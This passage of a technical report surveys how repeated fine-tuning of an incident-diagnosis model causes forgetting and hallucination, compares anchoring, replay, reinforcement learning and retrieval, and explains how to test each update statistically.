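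To find out why, Shuttleworth and colleagues broke each weight matrix into directions, each with its own strength. Full fine-tuning kept the strongest directions almost unchanged. LoRA added strong new directions that resembled none of the originals. The team called these "intruder dimensions". In a Llama 2 7B model trained on mathematics, reducing the strongest intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength reduced forgetting by a third and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%.

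These directions can build up over a series of updates. The team trained RoBERTa on six classification tasks in turn, merging each LoRA into the weights before starting a new one. Each task added more of these directions, and performance on earlier tasks fell faster than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks. So an advantage that LoRA shows after one update may disappear after a year of updates.

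This result comes from one small, older model that classifies text instead of generating it. O'Neill and colleagues' twenty-fact chain also merged a fresh LoRA after every update, so intruder dimensions may have contributed to its losses, but nobody has checked. Shuttleworth and colleagues suggest keeping a separate LoRA for each task and not merging them. That could work for an incident team if each LoRA covered a different product. It would work less well with one LoRA per month, because an engineer often can't tell which month's knowledge is needed for an outage.

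Penalising changes to the weights most important for earlier abilities can also reduce forgetting in LoRA fine-tuning. *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation*, a 2025 paper, reports that plain LoRA lost a substantial amount of earlier ability, and that adding this penalty reduced the loss by about 4 percentage points. A stronger penalty reduced forgetting further but slowed or limited new learning.

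### What to anchor the model to

An anchor is a reference that training penalises the model for leaving. It can be the earlier weights or the earlier model's outputs, and in Kaplan and colleagues' comparison the outputs worked much better. Their self-distillation method begins with one epoch of training on known facts, which teaches the model the question format. The team then freezes a copy as the "teacher" and continues training the "student" on known and unknown facts together, minimising

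L(θ) = L_task(θ) + λ × L_distill(θ; θ_T)

L_task is the ordinary SFT loss, which teaches the new answers. θ stands for the student's weights and θ_T for the teacher's, and λ sets the strength of the anchor. The second term is

L_distill = average over the batch of (τ² / |M|) Σⱼ KL( softmax(z_T,ⱼ / τ) ‖ softmax(z_S,ⱼ / τ) ),

where the sum runs over the |M| token positions in an example. At position *j*, z_T,ⱼ and z_S,ⱼ are the scores that the teacher and student give every possible next token, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. The temperature τ controls how sharply the comparison concentrates on the most probable tokens, and the factor τ² stops a change in temperature from greatly changing the strength of the penalty. The team used λ = 1 and τ = 0.5.

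The teacher's predictions don't reflect the new facts, so the two loss terms favour different answers. Suppose the training answer for the invented town of Bergadena is Greece, but the teacher gives Italy 60%, France 30% and Greece 10%. In the simplest case, with one-token answers and λ and τ both equal to 1, the total loss is lowest when the student's probabilities are halfway between the training answer and the teacher's, which gives Greece 55%, Italy 30% and France 15%. The student's top answer is then the new one, but it keeps the teacher's ranking of the alternatives. Ordinary SFT would keep pushing Greece towards 100%.

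The table compares this method with others on the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) most heavily penalises changes to weights that seem important for old knowledge.

| Method | Held-out known facts (%) | New facts learned (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 78.0 | 94.6 |
| Weight decay | 80.4 | 90.9 |
| Penalty for distance from earlier weights | 80.9 | 94.9 |
| EWC | 82.6 | 94.8 |
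| LoRA, rank 64 | 83.4 | 94.8 |
| Self-distillation | 90.8 | 93.4 |

Held-out accuracy had peaked at about 93%, so self-distillation lost about 2 points, while ordinary SFT lost 15. A stronger EWC penalty raised held-out accuracy to 86.9%, but the model learned only 44.4% of the new facts.

The interference account may explain why matching outputs works better than staying near the old weights. On this account, learning a new fact does harm by raising the score of its answer for similar subjects. A penalty on outputs grows when such a rival answer gains probability, whereas a penalty on weight changes is the same for harmful and harmless changes of equal size. In support of this, the team matched the student to the teacher on only the 76 tokens to which the teacher gave the highest probability at each position. This worked about as well as matching on the whole vocabulary, while matching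 on 76 random tokens gave no protection.

The method also worked on larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their accuracy on held-out facts ended at about 95%, compared with 85–86% after ordinary SFT. The gain was larger for partly known facts, where accuracy ended at 62–65% instead of 45–49%. The method did not improve accuracy on facts that the small model knew only weakly.

Self-distillation and attention-only training also kept accuracy on the held-out facts higher than ordinary SFT did when the training data was Alpaca instructions. Accuracy ended at 85.2% with self-distillation, 86.0% with attention-only training and 79.5% with ordinary SFT. A larger model compared the trained models' answers to 200 instructions with the dataset's own answers. It preferred the trained model's answers 52.3% of the time with self-distillation, 47.2% with attention-only training and 50.5% with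 ordinary SFT, up from about 39% before training. Differences of one or two points are within the variation between runs, so self-distillation did not clearly improve the answers compared with ordinary SFT, but it does not seem to have made them worse.

An anchor also preserves the teacher's faults. Kaplan and colleagues' teacher had just been trained for an epoch on questions that always came with an answer, so if it had stopped abstaining, the student would probably stop too. SEAT avoids this by anchoring a model to its original responses about unfamiliar names. A team that needs both kinds of protection could combine the two penalties, but should test whether the teacher still abstains before freezing it.

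#### Replay that the model writes itself

Self-distillation compares the two models on the new training examples. Marek and colleagues made the comparison on separate text resembling what the model had learned earlier:

L_total = L_new + λ × L_replay

L_new is the ordinary loss on the new material. L_replay is the KL divergence between the earlier model's predictions and the current model's on the replay text. A company usually can't obtain an open model's pre-training data, so the team had the earlier model write the replay text. In the 205-million-parameter test, the generated text reduced forgetting about as well as real pre-training text did.

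The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which the team trained on about 200,000 examples of Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. To generate replay text, they prompted the original model with only the marker that opens a document, and it produced passages resembling research papers, stories and code. The KL penalty almost eliminated forgetting on three tests of science and general knowledge. It worked equally well on text from another model's training data, but ordinary next-token training on that text increased forgetting, probably because it makes the model learn the text, while the KL penalty only trains the model to keep its previous predictions there.

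This protection requires spare capacity, as the team's English and Spanish experiment showed. Larger models did better, although replay made more difference than size.

Replay text generated without a topic in the prompt may also miss the facts an incident team cares about. A model can produce thousands of plausible documents without once naming the team that owns a particular billing service. Adding questions about old services and penalising changes in the answers would probably be safer. The earlier model's answers need checking first, because the penalty would also preserve any errors in them.

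### Learning from the model's own answers

SFT trains a model towards answers that someone else wrote, while on-policy training adjusts the probabilities of answers the model writes itself. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared SFT with on-policy reinforcement learning by training the 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 on mathematics, chemistry questions and the use of software tools, with dozens of settings. When both methods performed equally well on the new skill, reinforcement learning left scores on six older benchmarks nearly unchanged, while SFT lowered them. The reward depended only on whether an answer was correct, with no penalty for departing from the original model.

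The team found that they could predict forgetting from the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task alone. In the language models, a curve based on this divergence accounted for 71% of the variation in forgetting. In a small image-recognition network, where the researchers could measure more precisely, it accounted for 96%.

The small network could label an even digit with any even number and an odd digit with any odd number, so many sets of labels were equally correct. When the team used SFT with the correct labels closest to the network's existing predictions, it caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning tends to find such solutions by itself, because it reinforces answers the model already gives fairly often.

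This also makes reinforcement learning weak at teaching facts. Suppose a model gives the new owner of a service a probability of one in a million, and training samples eight answers to each question. The right owner would appear in about one in 125,000 rounds. In the other rounds, there would be no correct answer to reward, so the model would have nothing to learn from. Reinforcement learning is therefore better suited to improving how a model diagnoses incidents than to teaching it who owns each service.

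*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) introduced a way to train on-policy without a reward. In self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the teacher is the same model with a worked example in its prompt. The student sees only the task, writes an answer, and moves its probabilities at each token towards the teacher's. In tests of skills and knowledge, SDFT learned more than SFT and forgot less. With SDFT, a single model also learned several skills in sequence without getting worse at the earlier ones.

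#### Why distillation succeeded in one study and failed in another

In O'Neill and colleagues' chain of twenty facts, distillation retained less than ordinary SFT on varied examples, but in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments, it greatly reduced forgetting. These results seem to conflict largely because "distillation" refers to methods with different purposes in the two studies.

O'Neill and colleagues used distillation to teach new facts. Their teacher had the new fact in its prompt, so the student had to change its behaviour to match. Kaplan and colleagues taught the facts through ordinary SFT and used distillation only to preserve the student's old behaviour, by having it copy a teacher that had never seen the new facts.

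SDFT belongs with the teaching methods. *iSDFT* (2026), which proposes a modified version, describes the original as pushing the student to match the teacher completely, while leaving it as free to change as possible. Training on the student's own answers can still limit the side effects. This may be enough protection when teaching skills the model can already partly perform, but not when teaching a series of facts that contradict what it knows.

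The studies also differ in their data and in the number of updates, and Kaplan and colleagues tested only one update. The best-supported design for an incident team is probably SFT on varied examples of each new fact, with a frozen earlier copy of the model as an anchor. No experiment has yet tested that combination over a long series of updates.

### Continue from the last version or start again

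If each update is anchored only to the previous month's model, losses can accumulate from one update to the next. Comparing each new model with the original as well as the previous version would reveal this drift.

Instead of fine-tuning each model from the previous one, a team can return to the base model and train on its whole archive, after correcting or removing tickets that have turned out to be wrong. In a chain of updates, deleting a false ticket doesn't remove what the model learned from it.

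Restarting does less to protect facts the base model knew before any fine-tuning. In the overlap formula, the risk to such a fact depends on its total overlap with everything the model has learned since, regardless of the number of runs. Learning about a year of new services could therefore disturb the fact about as much in one run as in twelve, so a restarted model still needs an anchor or replay.

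A restart takes little computation for an archive the size of a typical incident collection. Yamamoto and Kawahara trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 25,600 short texts in about 52 minutes on one Nvidia H100 chip. Training a similar model once on the 35,820 root causes from Microsoft would probably take a few hours at most. Updating saved a lot of computation in the experiment on eleven years of web text, but those runs used hundreds of billions of tokens. With an archive this small, a team can restart regularly and use quick updates only for urgent changes in between.

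The table summarises what each method protected in these experiments and in the ones described earlier.

| Method | What it preserved | Main costs | Tested over repeated updates? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known facts only | Well-known facts | Teaches no new facts and can hurt weakly known ones | No |
| Attention-only training | Well-known facts | Teaches almost no new facts and needs a narrower freeze in larger models | No |
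| LoRA | General abilities, usually, after one update | Sensitive to its settings and often learns less | Yes, and it forgot more than full fine-tuning over six tasks |
| FINCH | General abilities and recognition of false answers | Requires a search for the base rate, and confidence still becomes less reliable | No |
| Self-distillation from a frozen copy | Well-known and partly known facts | Runs a second copy of the model during training | No |
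| KL penalty on replay text | General knowledge and predictions on earlier text | Requires generated text, extra computation and spare capacity | Only on four arithmetic tasks, in a 2-million-parameter model |
| Reinforcement learning | General abilities | Needs a reward and many sampled answers, and is poorly suited to unfamiliar facts | No |
| SDFT | Earlier skills | Needs worked examples and answers generated during training | Yes, on skills; similar methods kept 27–31% of facts in the twenty-fact chain |
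| Varied examples | Some of the facts taught earlier | Someone has to write or generate many texts per fact | Yes, with 46% accuracy on earlier facts after twenty updates |
| PASTA | Most general ability in Japanese | Hundreds of generated texts per article | No, only seven cycles over the same articles |
| SEAT | Abstention on unfamiliar questions | Needs an original model that already abstains well | No |
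| Restarting from the base model | Archived facts, by training on them again | Requires a maintained archive and a full run each time | Yes, on web text at intervals of about two years |

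## Using retrieval instead of further fine-tuning

A team can also keep its model's answers current without changing the weights by using retrieval, in which a search program finds documents relevant to a question and adds them to the prompt. When a service gets a new owner, someone edits one document, and the model's next answer can name that owner. Retrieval requires no further training, so no old facts are lost from the weights. Mistakes are easier to undo, too, because a false ticket deleted from the document store no longer affects later searches.

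### One incident from alert to diagnosis

RCACopilot, the Microsoft system whose paper made the original claim about fine-tuning, works this way. The conference version, *Automatic Root Cause Analysis via Large Language Models for Cloud Incidents* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2024), uses the example of an email server that could not look up the addresses of other machines.

1. A monitor raises an alert because two test connections have failed with the error "No such host is known". The type of alert selects a "handler", a workflow that on-call engineers wrote for such alerts.
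2. The handler collects error logs, exception traces and network counts. These show 15,276 open UDP sockets (network connection points), of which a single process holds 14,923.
3. GPT-4 condenses this material to about 120 words.
4. A search program compares the incident with past ones and picks the five most similar, each from a different root-cause category.
5. GPT-4 reads the new summary and the five old ones with their categories, picks the case most likely to share the same cause, and explains its choice. It can also answer "Unseen incident". Here the matching case has the label "HubPortExhaustion", which means that the machine had run out of ports.

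The search in the fourth step scores two incidents *a* and *b* by

similarity(a, b) = 1 / (1 + distance(a, b)) × e^(−α |T(a) − T(b)|),

where the distance is between vectors that represent the incidents' diagnostic text, T is the date and α is 0.3. If T counts days, a gap of ten days cuts the similarity to about 5% of what it would otherwise be.

This preference for recent cases reflects how incidents recur. In the year of data Chen and colleagues studied, 93.8% of recurring incidents reappeared within 20 days. One cause, an invalid customer setting, produced 11 incidents in 15 days. Retrieval can use a case that an engineer closed yesterday, while a model retrained monthly would miss many repeats.

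The table shows how well each method sorted incidents into root-cause categories. Micro-F1 is in effect the share of incidents sorted correctly and, unlike macro-F1, gives common categories more weight.

| Method | Micro-F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| RCACopilot with GPT-4 | 0.766 | 0.533 |
| RCACopilot with GPT-3.5 | 0.761 | 0.505 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 | 0.103 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4 with no past cases | 0.026 | 0.004 |

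RCACopilot did almost as well with GPT-3.5 as with GPT-4, so a stronger model does not explain its lead over the fine-tuned model. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model worked from the raw diagnostic data, without summaries or past cases. It also had only about 490 training incidents, and the whole dataset averaged about four incidents per category. Retrieval can succeed with a single earlier example, because the model only has to recognise the match and copy its label. If the split between training and test incidents was random instead of chronological, some of the "past" cases may also have happened after the incident being diagnosed.

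### GPT-4 with past cases against fine-tuned GPT-3

Zhang and colleagues ran a much larger test at Microsoft, with 101,308 incidents. They searched the oldest 98,308 for similar cases and tested on the newest 1,000. The model had to write the root cause instead of choosing a category. With 20 past cases in its prompt, GPT-4 scored 24.8% higher than a fine-tuned GPT-3, on average across six measures of similarity to the engineers' accounts. The owners of 28 incidents rated GPT-4's answers 2.47 out of 5 for correctness, compared with 1.72 for the fine-tuned model.

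The two systems used different base models. On ROUGE-L, which measures shared sequences of words, GPT-4 scored 19.9 with past cases and 10.3 without them, while the fine-tuned GPT-3 scored 14.4. GPT-3.5-turbo scored 12.3 with past cases, so retrieval beat fine-tuning only with the stronger model. The systems also had different amounts of data, as GPT-3 was fine-tuned on 20,000 incidents, about a fifth of those available to the search.

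Most of the improvement came from the content of the retrieved cases. Twenty random cases improved GPT-4's scores by about 6% over no cases, and twenty relevant ones by about 50%. Filling the prompt with cases lowered the scores by roughly a tenth, probably because many were irrelevant.

Neither Microsoft study counted false statements or followed a model through successive updates, so neither can show whether retrieval prevents hallucination from increasing over time.

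### Half a million changes to Wikidata

*Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) offers a closer comparison. The researchers built WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 questions and answers drawn from changes to Wikidata, a public database of facts, between February and July 2024. The changes arrived in eight batches, and the researchers tested five open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters after each one. The table gives the range of accuracy across the models, in per cent, averaged over the eight batches.

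| Method | Questions as taught | Reworded questions | Questions that combine two facts | Similar facts that should stay the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 41–50 | 39–48 | 35–44 | 40–49 |
| Continual LoRA | 29–63 | 26–57 | 20–44 | 21–46 |
| Continual LoRA with merging | 60–67 | 55–62 | 45–50 | 53–58 |
| Retrieval | 95–99 | 82–86 | 45–52 | 49–57 |

Retrieval did much better than further fine-tuning on the new facts, but it roughly doubled the time to process each question. Its best scores overstate its accuracy because the document store contained the exact test questions. Accuracy fell to 69–75% when another model rewrote the questions in the voice of a character such as a pirate or detective.

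Continual LoRA, which trained a single LoRA on each batch in turn, learned new facts well for about the first 100,000 changes, then declined, in places to below the level of a model with no updates. Merging made it much more stable. After each batch, this step moved the weights only a quarter of the way from their previous values towards the newly trained ones. The merged models forgot little, and later batches sometimes improved their answers about earlier ones. This is a good result for continued fine-tuning over eight rounds, but the models still learned far fewer of the new facts than retrieval supplied.

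With retrieval, accuracy on reworded questions from earlier batches also fell as the document store grew, because the search returned only two entries and newer ones displaced those that were relevant. Questions that combined two facts were even harder. The search found both facts for only 10% of them, and even then the models rarely combined the two.

Thede and colleagues also tested knowledge editing, which changes a model's weights to alter particular facts without a full round of training. ROME, one such method, finds the layer most responsible for a fact and adds a small matrix that produces the new answer. MEMIT spreads many edits over several layers. WISE stores its edits as separate weights and turns them on or off depending on the question.

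None of these methods stayed accurate over long sequences of edits. With ROME and MEMIT, Llama 2 7B's accuracy on the edited facts dropped to near zero within the first few hundred edits. WISE performed about as well as retrieval for fewer than 500 edits, then fell to the level of the original model within 10,000. An incident team might use editing for one or two urgent corrections, but not for a year of changes.

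### Missing and outdated documents

The survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) reports that retrieval is now the default when companies need a model to answer questions about their own documents, but that this moves the reliability problem from the model to the search. *Generation-Augmented Generation* (2026) explains why private, fast-changing material is especially difficult for retrieval. Splitting documents into passages scatters the evidence, and a search that returns a fixed number of passages may miss some of it.

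Outdated documents can be worse than missing ones. In *HoH* (Ouyang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), models answered questions about facts that had changed on Wikipedia, scoring 1 for a right answer, 0 for admitting uncertainty and −1 for a wrong answer. Adding an outdated passage beside the current one lowered scores by at least 20%. When the search found only outdated passages, models that would otherwise have said "unknown" gave confident wrong answers. This happened even though the prompt included the current date, each document's date and an instruction to prefer the latest information.

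An outdated document can also override a correct answer in the weights. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) collected 317 reversals of official guidance in medicine, law, software and platform policy. When a model had answered a question correctly by itself and was then shown a single outdated document, Llama changed to a wrong answer in 30% of cases and Qwen in 37%. When the prompt also told the models to follow the document, the rates rose to 66% and 75%. Answers to software questions changed least often.

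Models handled outdated documents much better when told when a document stops applying than when given only its date. In one test, models saw the same document with two different current dates, one before and one after the guidance had changed. They seldom adjusted their answers properly from dates alone. When the prompt stated the expiry date in a small table, the largest Qwen and Llama models switched to the right answer in all 50 cases. Smaller models improved less. So when a service moves to a new team, its old ownership page needs an end date, even if a newer page sits beside it.

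The reverse problem arises when the store holds only recent facts. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) gave models a store of facts from 2024 and 2025, then asked about earlier events as well as recent ones. One question was who was the world's richest person in March 2014. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Events before 2024 | Single facts from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|
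| No update | 46% | 11% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 35% | 71% |
| Ordinary retrieval | 11% | 80% |
| Retrieval with a timeline | 50% | 92% |

Ordinary retrieval damaged answers about the past more than fine-tuning did, even though it left the weights unchanged. The timeline method, Chronos, sorts the retrieved facts by date and prompts the model to add older events from memory before it answers. Removing the step that adds older events cut GPT-4o's accuracy on questions about the past from 64% to 6%. The answers were evidently still stored in the model, but recent facts in the prompt kept it from giving them.

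### When the documents do not contain the answer

A search nearly always returns something, even if no document answers the question. *DeclineCraft* tests whether models then decline to answer. It uses a snapshot of a wiki about the video game Minecraft from the end of March 2025. Of its 1,000 questions, 300 are about things the wiki did not cover until later, such as how much protection copper horse armor gives.

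The right response is to say that the available information does not cover copper armor. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without documents, invented a value of 8 points (the true value is 4). Qwen3 32B had documents about other kinds of armor and replied that copper armor did not exist and would therefore give 0 points. The benchmark counts both responses as failures to abstain. The table gives averages over 27 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning.

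| Condition | Correct abstention on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| One search | 56.4% | 68.5% |
| Up to two further searches at the model's request | 46.4% | 69.3% |

Retrieval therefore helped models recognise gaps in their knowledge as well as answer questions. Still, they failed to abstain properly on more than four in ten unanswerable questions, and larger models did no better. Extra searching made abstention worse and barely improved accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B searched once and correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, then searched again and answered from a passage about a different creature, the Magma Cube. An incident model could make the same mistake with "checkout-cache-west" if the only tickets it finds are about "checkout-cache-east".

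### What to leave to fine-tuning

Fine-tuning is still useful for things that change slowly, such as the format of a report or a method of diagnosis. *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) compared fine-tuning and retrieval on multiple-choice questions about events in 2024. Three models of about 7 billion parameters scored 28–33% unaided, 32–39% after further training on the raw text, 65–75% with retrieval and 81–88% after supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers.

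Much of the gain that put fine-tuning ahead may come from practice with the type of question, which the researchers acknowledge is hard to separate from new knowledge. The training and test questions came from the same collection of event descriptions, and supervised fine-tuning also raised accuracy by more than 40 points on an older science test that didn't involve recent events. The fine-tuned models could only pick one of the listed options, so the scores don't measure abstention.

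Training the search program on a company's terminology may work better than training the language model on it. RCACopilot's search used FastText, a small text model that the team trained on Microsoft's own incidents in about ten seconds. When the team replaced it with a general-purpose model from OpenAI, micro-F1 fell from 0.766 to 0.257. Engineers can retrain a model this small whenever their vocabulary changes, without changing the language model that writes the diagnosis.

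### A rarely updated model with a current document store

These results favour updating the documents daily and the model only occasionally. Separating the two is technically simple. *To Memorize or to Retrieve* (2026) cites Atlas, a 2022 system, as performing strongly with a document store that engineers can update independently of the model. *Retrievable Gradients* (2026) proposes a hybrid that retrieves gradients, the signals that training uses to adjust weights, so that changes do not accumulate in the model.

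The evidence supports each half of the arrangement separately. The timeline experiment shows that a model with fixed weights can answer questions about both past and present well if the prompt organises the facts by date. As for occasional updates, Öncel and colleagues found that one round of training on broad, recent web text left most models better at questions about older events. Updating less often also means fewer rounds in which damage could build up.

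No study in this report has followed the combination of fine-tuning and retrieval through a year of changes and counted false statements. *DeclineCraft* comes closest. It tested models fine-tuned to abstain, which became too cautious even with retrieved documents to work from. An incident team could instead train a model on tickets paired with the documents a search would return, including some tickets where the documents don't reveal the cause and the correct answer is that the cause is unknown.

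## Testing each update for new hallucinations

A team can check whether its model is getting worse by asking it the same questions after every update and comparing the answers one by one. This requires a fixed set of questions, several versions of the model, and a rule for rejecting updates, written before the team sees any results.

### Choosing the questions

The test set should cover old facts that still hold, changed facts, newly taught facts, and things the model cannot know. To choose the old facts, the team can sample several answers to each candidate question before the first update, then keep the questions the model usually gets right and some that it gets right only occasionally. If the team sampled one answer per question and kept the questions the model got right, some of those answers would be lucky guesses, so accuracy would fall on the next run even if the model had not changed.

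The old facts used in the test should be kept out of the training data. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) followed 43 biological terms whose database identifiers a model already knew. During fine-tuning, the model forgot identifiers that were missing from the training data significantly more often than those that were included. A team that trains on its test questions therefore checks only facts that the training has helped preserve. If the team uses replay, it should replay old facts that are not in the test.

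New and changed facts have to be in the training data, so for these the team instead keeps the wording of the test questions out of training. Some of the questions should require using the fact, not just repeating it. In the study of twenty successive facts, O'Neill and colleagues compared fifteen training methods. The methods that, after one update, left a model able to recite a fact but not use it also tended to keep the fewest facts after twenty updates (a rank correlation of −0.68).

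The team can create unanswerable questions by inventing service names or deleting the decisive log line from a real ticket. *AbstentionBench* similarly made unanswerable maths and science questions by copying answerable ones and removing the context before the final question. Testing a model on both versions also shows whether it has started to abstain when it shouldn't.

The answer key should be the kind of dated timeline described earlier, so that the grader can recognise outdated answers. When a service changes hands, the question about it moves from the old facts to the changed ones. If the team saves every model's answers, it can mark earlier versions of the model against the new key without running them again.

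### Which versions to run

The team should test the new version on the same questions as the previous version and a frozen copy from before the first update. If the budget allows, it should also test the fully retrained model from the earlier comparison. Comparing the new version with the previous one shows what the latest update did, while comparing it with the frozen copy reveals slower damage. A rise in the hallucination rate of half a point a month is hard to detect, but it adds up to six points in a year. If a fault also appears in the retrained model, it probably comes from the data or the training method, not from the chain of updates.

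It also helps to run the previous version twice, because an unchanged model can give different answers to the same question. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, ran Llama 3.1 8B twice with identical settings on about 25,000 benchmark questions. Although the model was set to always pick the most probable token, 1.3% of the scores switched between right and wrong. Different hardware or serving software raised that to as much as 2.8%. Tiny rounding errors are enough to cause such switches.

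### Scoring the answers

The team should record right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately, rather than only a single accuracy score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains that if a right answer scores one point and anything else scores zero, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Nine of the ten popular benchmarks in its review gave no credit for admitting ignorance, and the tenth gave partial credit. A team that always deploys the most accurate version will therefore tend to select for guessing. Retrieval doesn't remove this incentive, since guessing still scores better than abstaining whenever the search finds nothing useful.

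They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. An answer with probability *p* of being right then earns, on average,

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *t*. A threshold of 0.5 costs one point per wrong answer, 0.75 costs three and 0.9 costs nine. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3.) An incident team could set the threshold from its own costs. If a right diagnosis saves ten minutes and a false one wastes thirty, a wrong answer should cost three points.

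Every update should be tested with the same prompts, because changing their layout can shift scores. *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect* (Zhuang, Li and Fan, 2026) found that switching among three prompt layouts changed scores on the MMLU exam by 2 to 10 points, while compressing the models' weights changed benchmark scores by at most 3.2 points. The study used only 50 questions per layout, so part of that range is noise.

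The grader is usually another language model, and it makes mistakes. The grader in *AbstentionBench* correctly judged whether a response was an abstention 88% of the time. In *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), two people checked more than 120 claims from ten responses, which took about ten hours. They agreed on whether the cited source supported the claim in 92.5% of cases, and the automatic grader matched their agreed labels 87.9% of the time.

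Errors of this size make real changes harder to detect. Suppose a grader correctly labels 88% of wrong answers and 88% of all other responses. A true rise in wrong answers from 10% to 12% then appears as a rise from 19.6% to 21.1%, and the team needs almost three times as many questions to detect it as it would with a perfect grader.

The grader may also treat the new version differently. In *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (2026), a model's strict score on school maths problems fell by 38 points after 30 successive updates that each taught it a fact. The model often left out the marker that the grader looked for, which accounted for 24 of those points. With a more lenient grader, the score fell by 14 points. A person should therefore read a sample of answers from every version, especially those that the grader marked differently before and after the update.

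### How many questions

Suppose the team wants to detect a rise in the hallucination rate from 10% to 12%. It wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise and a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each model answered its own separate sample of questions, each would need

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.02² ≈ 3,800.

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection.

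Giving both models the same questions usually takes far fewer, as Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends. Some questions are harder than others, and in separate samples one model may happen to get more of the hard ones. With shared questions, that source of noise largely cancels out. What remains depends on ρ, the share of questions on which one model is wrong and the other isn't. Rearranging the formula from Zhuang and colleagues gives

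n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × ρ / 0.02².

| Share of questions where only one model is wrong | Questions needed |
|---|---|
| 4% | 785 |
| 6% | 1,180 |
| 10% | 1,960 |
| 19.6% | 3,850 |

The last row assumes that the two models' errors are independent, so that one is right and the other wrong on 19.6% of questions (0.10 × 0.88 + 0.90 × 0.12 = 0.196). The advantage disappears in that case, but successive versions of one model normally share most of their errors. In the web updates of Öncel and colleagues, 8.5% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to older multiple-choice questions changed between right and wrong. At that rate, the test would need about 1,670 questions.

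Kübler and colleagues judge the result with a version of McNemar's test, which ignores every question where the two models score the same. For example, an update might change 72 of 1,200 answers, with 48 becoming wrong and 24 no longer wrong. If the update had done no harm, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of 48 or more going the bad way would be about 0.3%. Someone who compared only the overall error rates, 10% before and 12% after, would put the chance of such a rise at about 6% and might dismiss it.

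These calculations assume that the questions are independent, which five rewordings of one question are not. Miller found that grouping related questions correctly could triple the margin of error, and a test would need nine times as many questions to compensate. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) accounts for this dependence by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, to estimate the error.

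A test for factual forgetting has to include facts that the model reliably knows, because those are the facts on which accuracy collapsed in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment. It therefore can't use a shortcut that works for testing compressed models. Kübler and colleagues suggest dropping questions whose score never changes over repeated runs, which removed 5,604 of the 12,032 questions in one benchmark, but this would also drop the questions that the model always answers correctly.

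### Three updates to an incident model

In this invented example, a team builds a test after deploying three monthly updates. The test has 1,200 questions about old facts, 300 about changed facts, 300 about new facts and 200 that have no answer. Each month accounts for a third of the changed facts and a third of the new ones. The team marks every version against the answers that were true at the end of March, so the earlier columns also show how the model would have done by then without the later updates. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, wrong answers and abstentions.

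| Kind of question | Frozen copy | January | February | March | Retrained on everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old facts that still hold | 80 / 8 / 12 | 80 / 9 / 11 | 79 / 18 / 3 | 70 / 28 / 2 | 79 / 18 / 3 |
| Changed facts | 0 / 90 / 10 | 28 / 63 / 9 | 54 / 43 / 3 | 60 / 38 / 2 | 84 / 13 / 3 |
| New facts | 0 / 20 / 80 | 30 / 15 / 55 | 58 / 36 / 6 | 80 / 18 / 2 | 86 / 11 / 3 |
| No answer available | 0 / 25 / 75 | 0 / 27 / 73 | 0 / 88 / 12 | 0 / 90 / 10 | 0 / 86 / 14 |

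In January's update, the model learned most of that month's facts and lost almost nothing it already knew. On the old facts, 36 answers became wrong and 24 stopped being wrong. Chance alone would produce a net increase at least this large about 8% of the time.

In February, the model stopped abstaining and began to guess instead, though it still answered 79% of questions about the old facts correctly, compared with 80% before. The model retrained from the base guesses almost as often, so starting over would not help. The problem is probably the training data. The team should add tickets whose cause nobody found, or use a penalty like the one in SEAT.

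A team that counted only right answers would have missed this, because February's version gets 1,284 right, the most of the four versions. With three points off for each wrong answer, January's version scores −54, the frozen copy −468, February's −603 and March's −792. By that measure, keeping the frozen copy would have been better than deploying February's version.

The March version of the model gave wrong answers to 132 questions about old facts that February's version had answered correctly, and corrected only 24 of February's errors. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) calls each such loss a negative flip and measures them as a share of the earlier right answers, here 132 of 948, or 14%. The paper tests whether warning signs, such as low confidence or a large shift in the model's probabilities, can identify such losses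 without an answer key. No sign worked best for every task and every pair of models.

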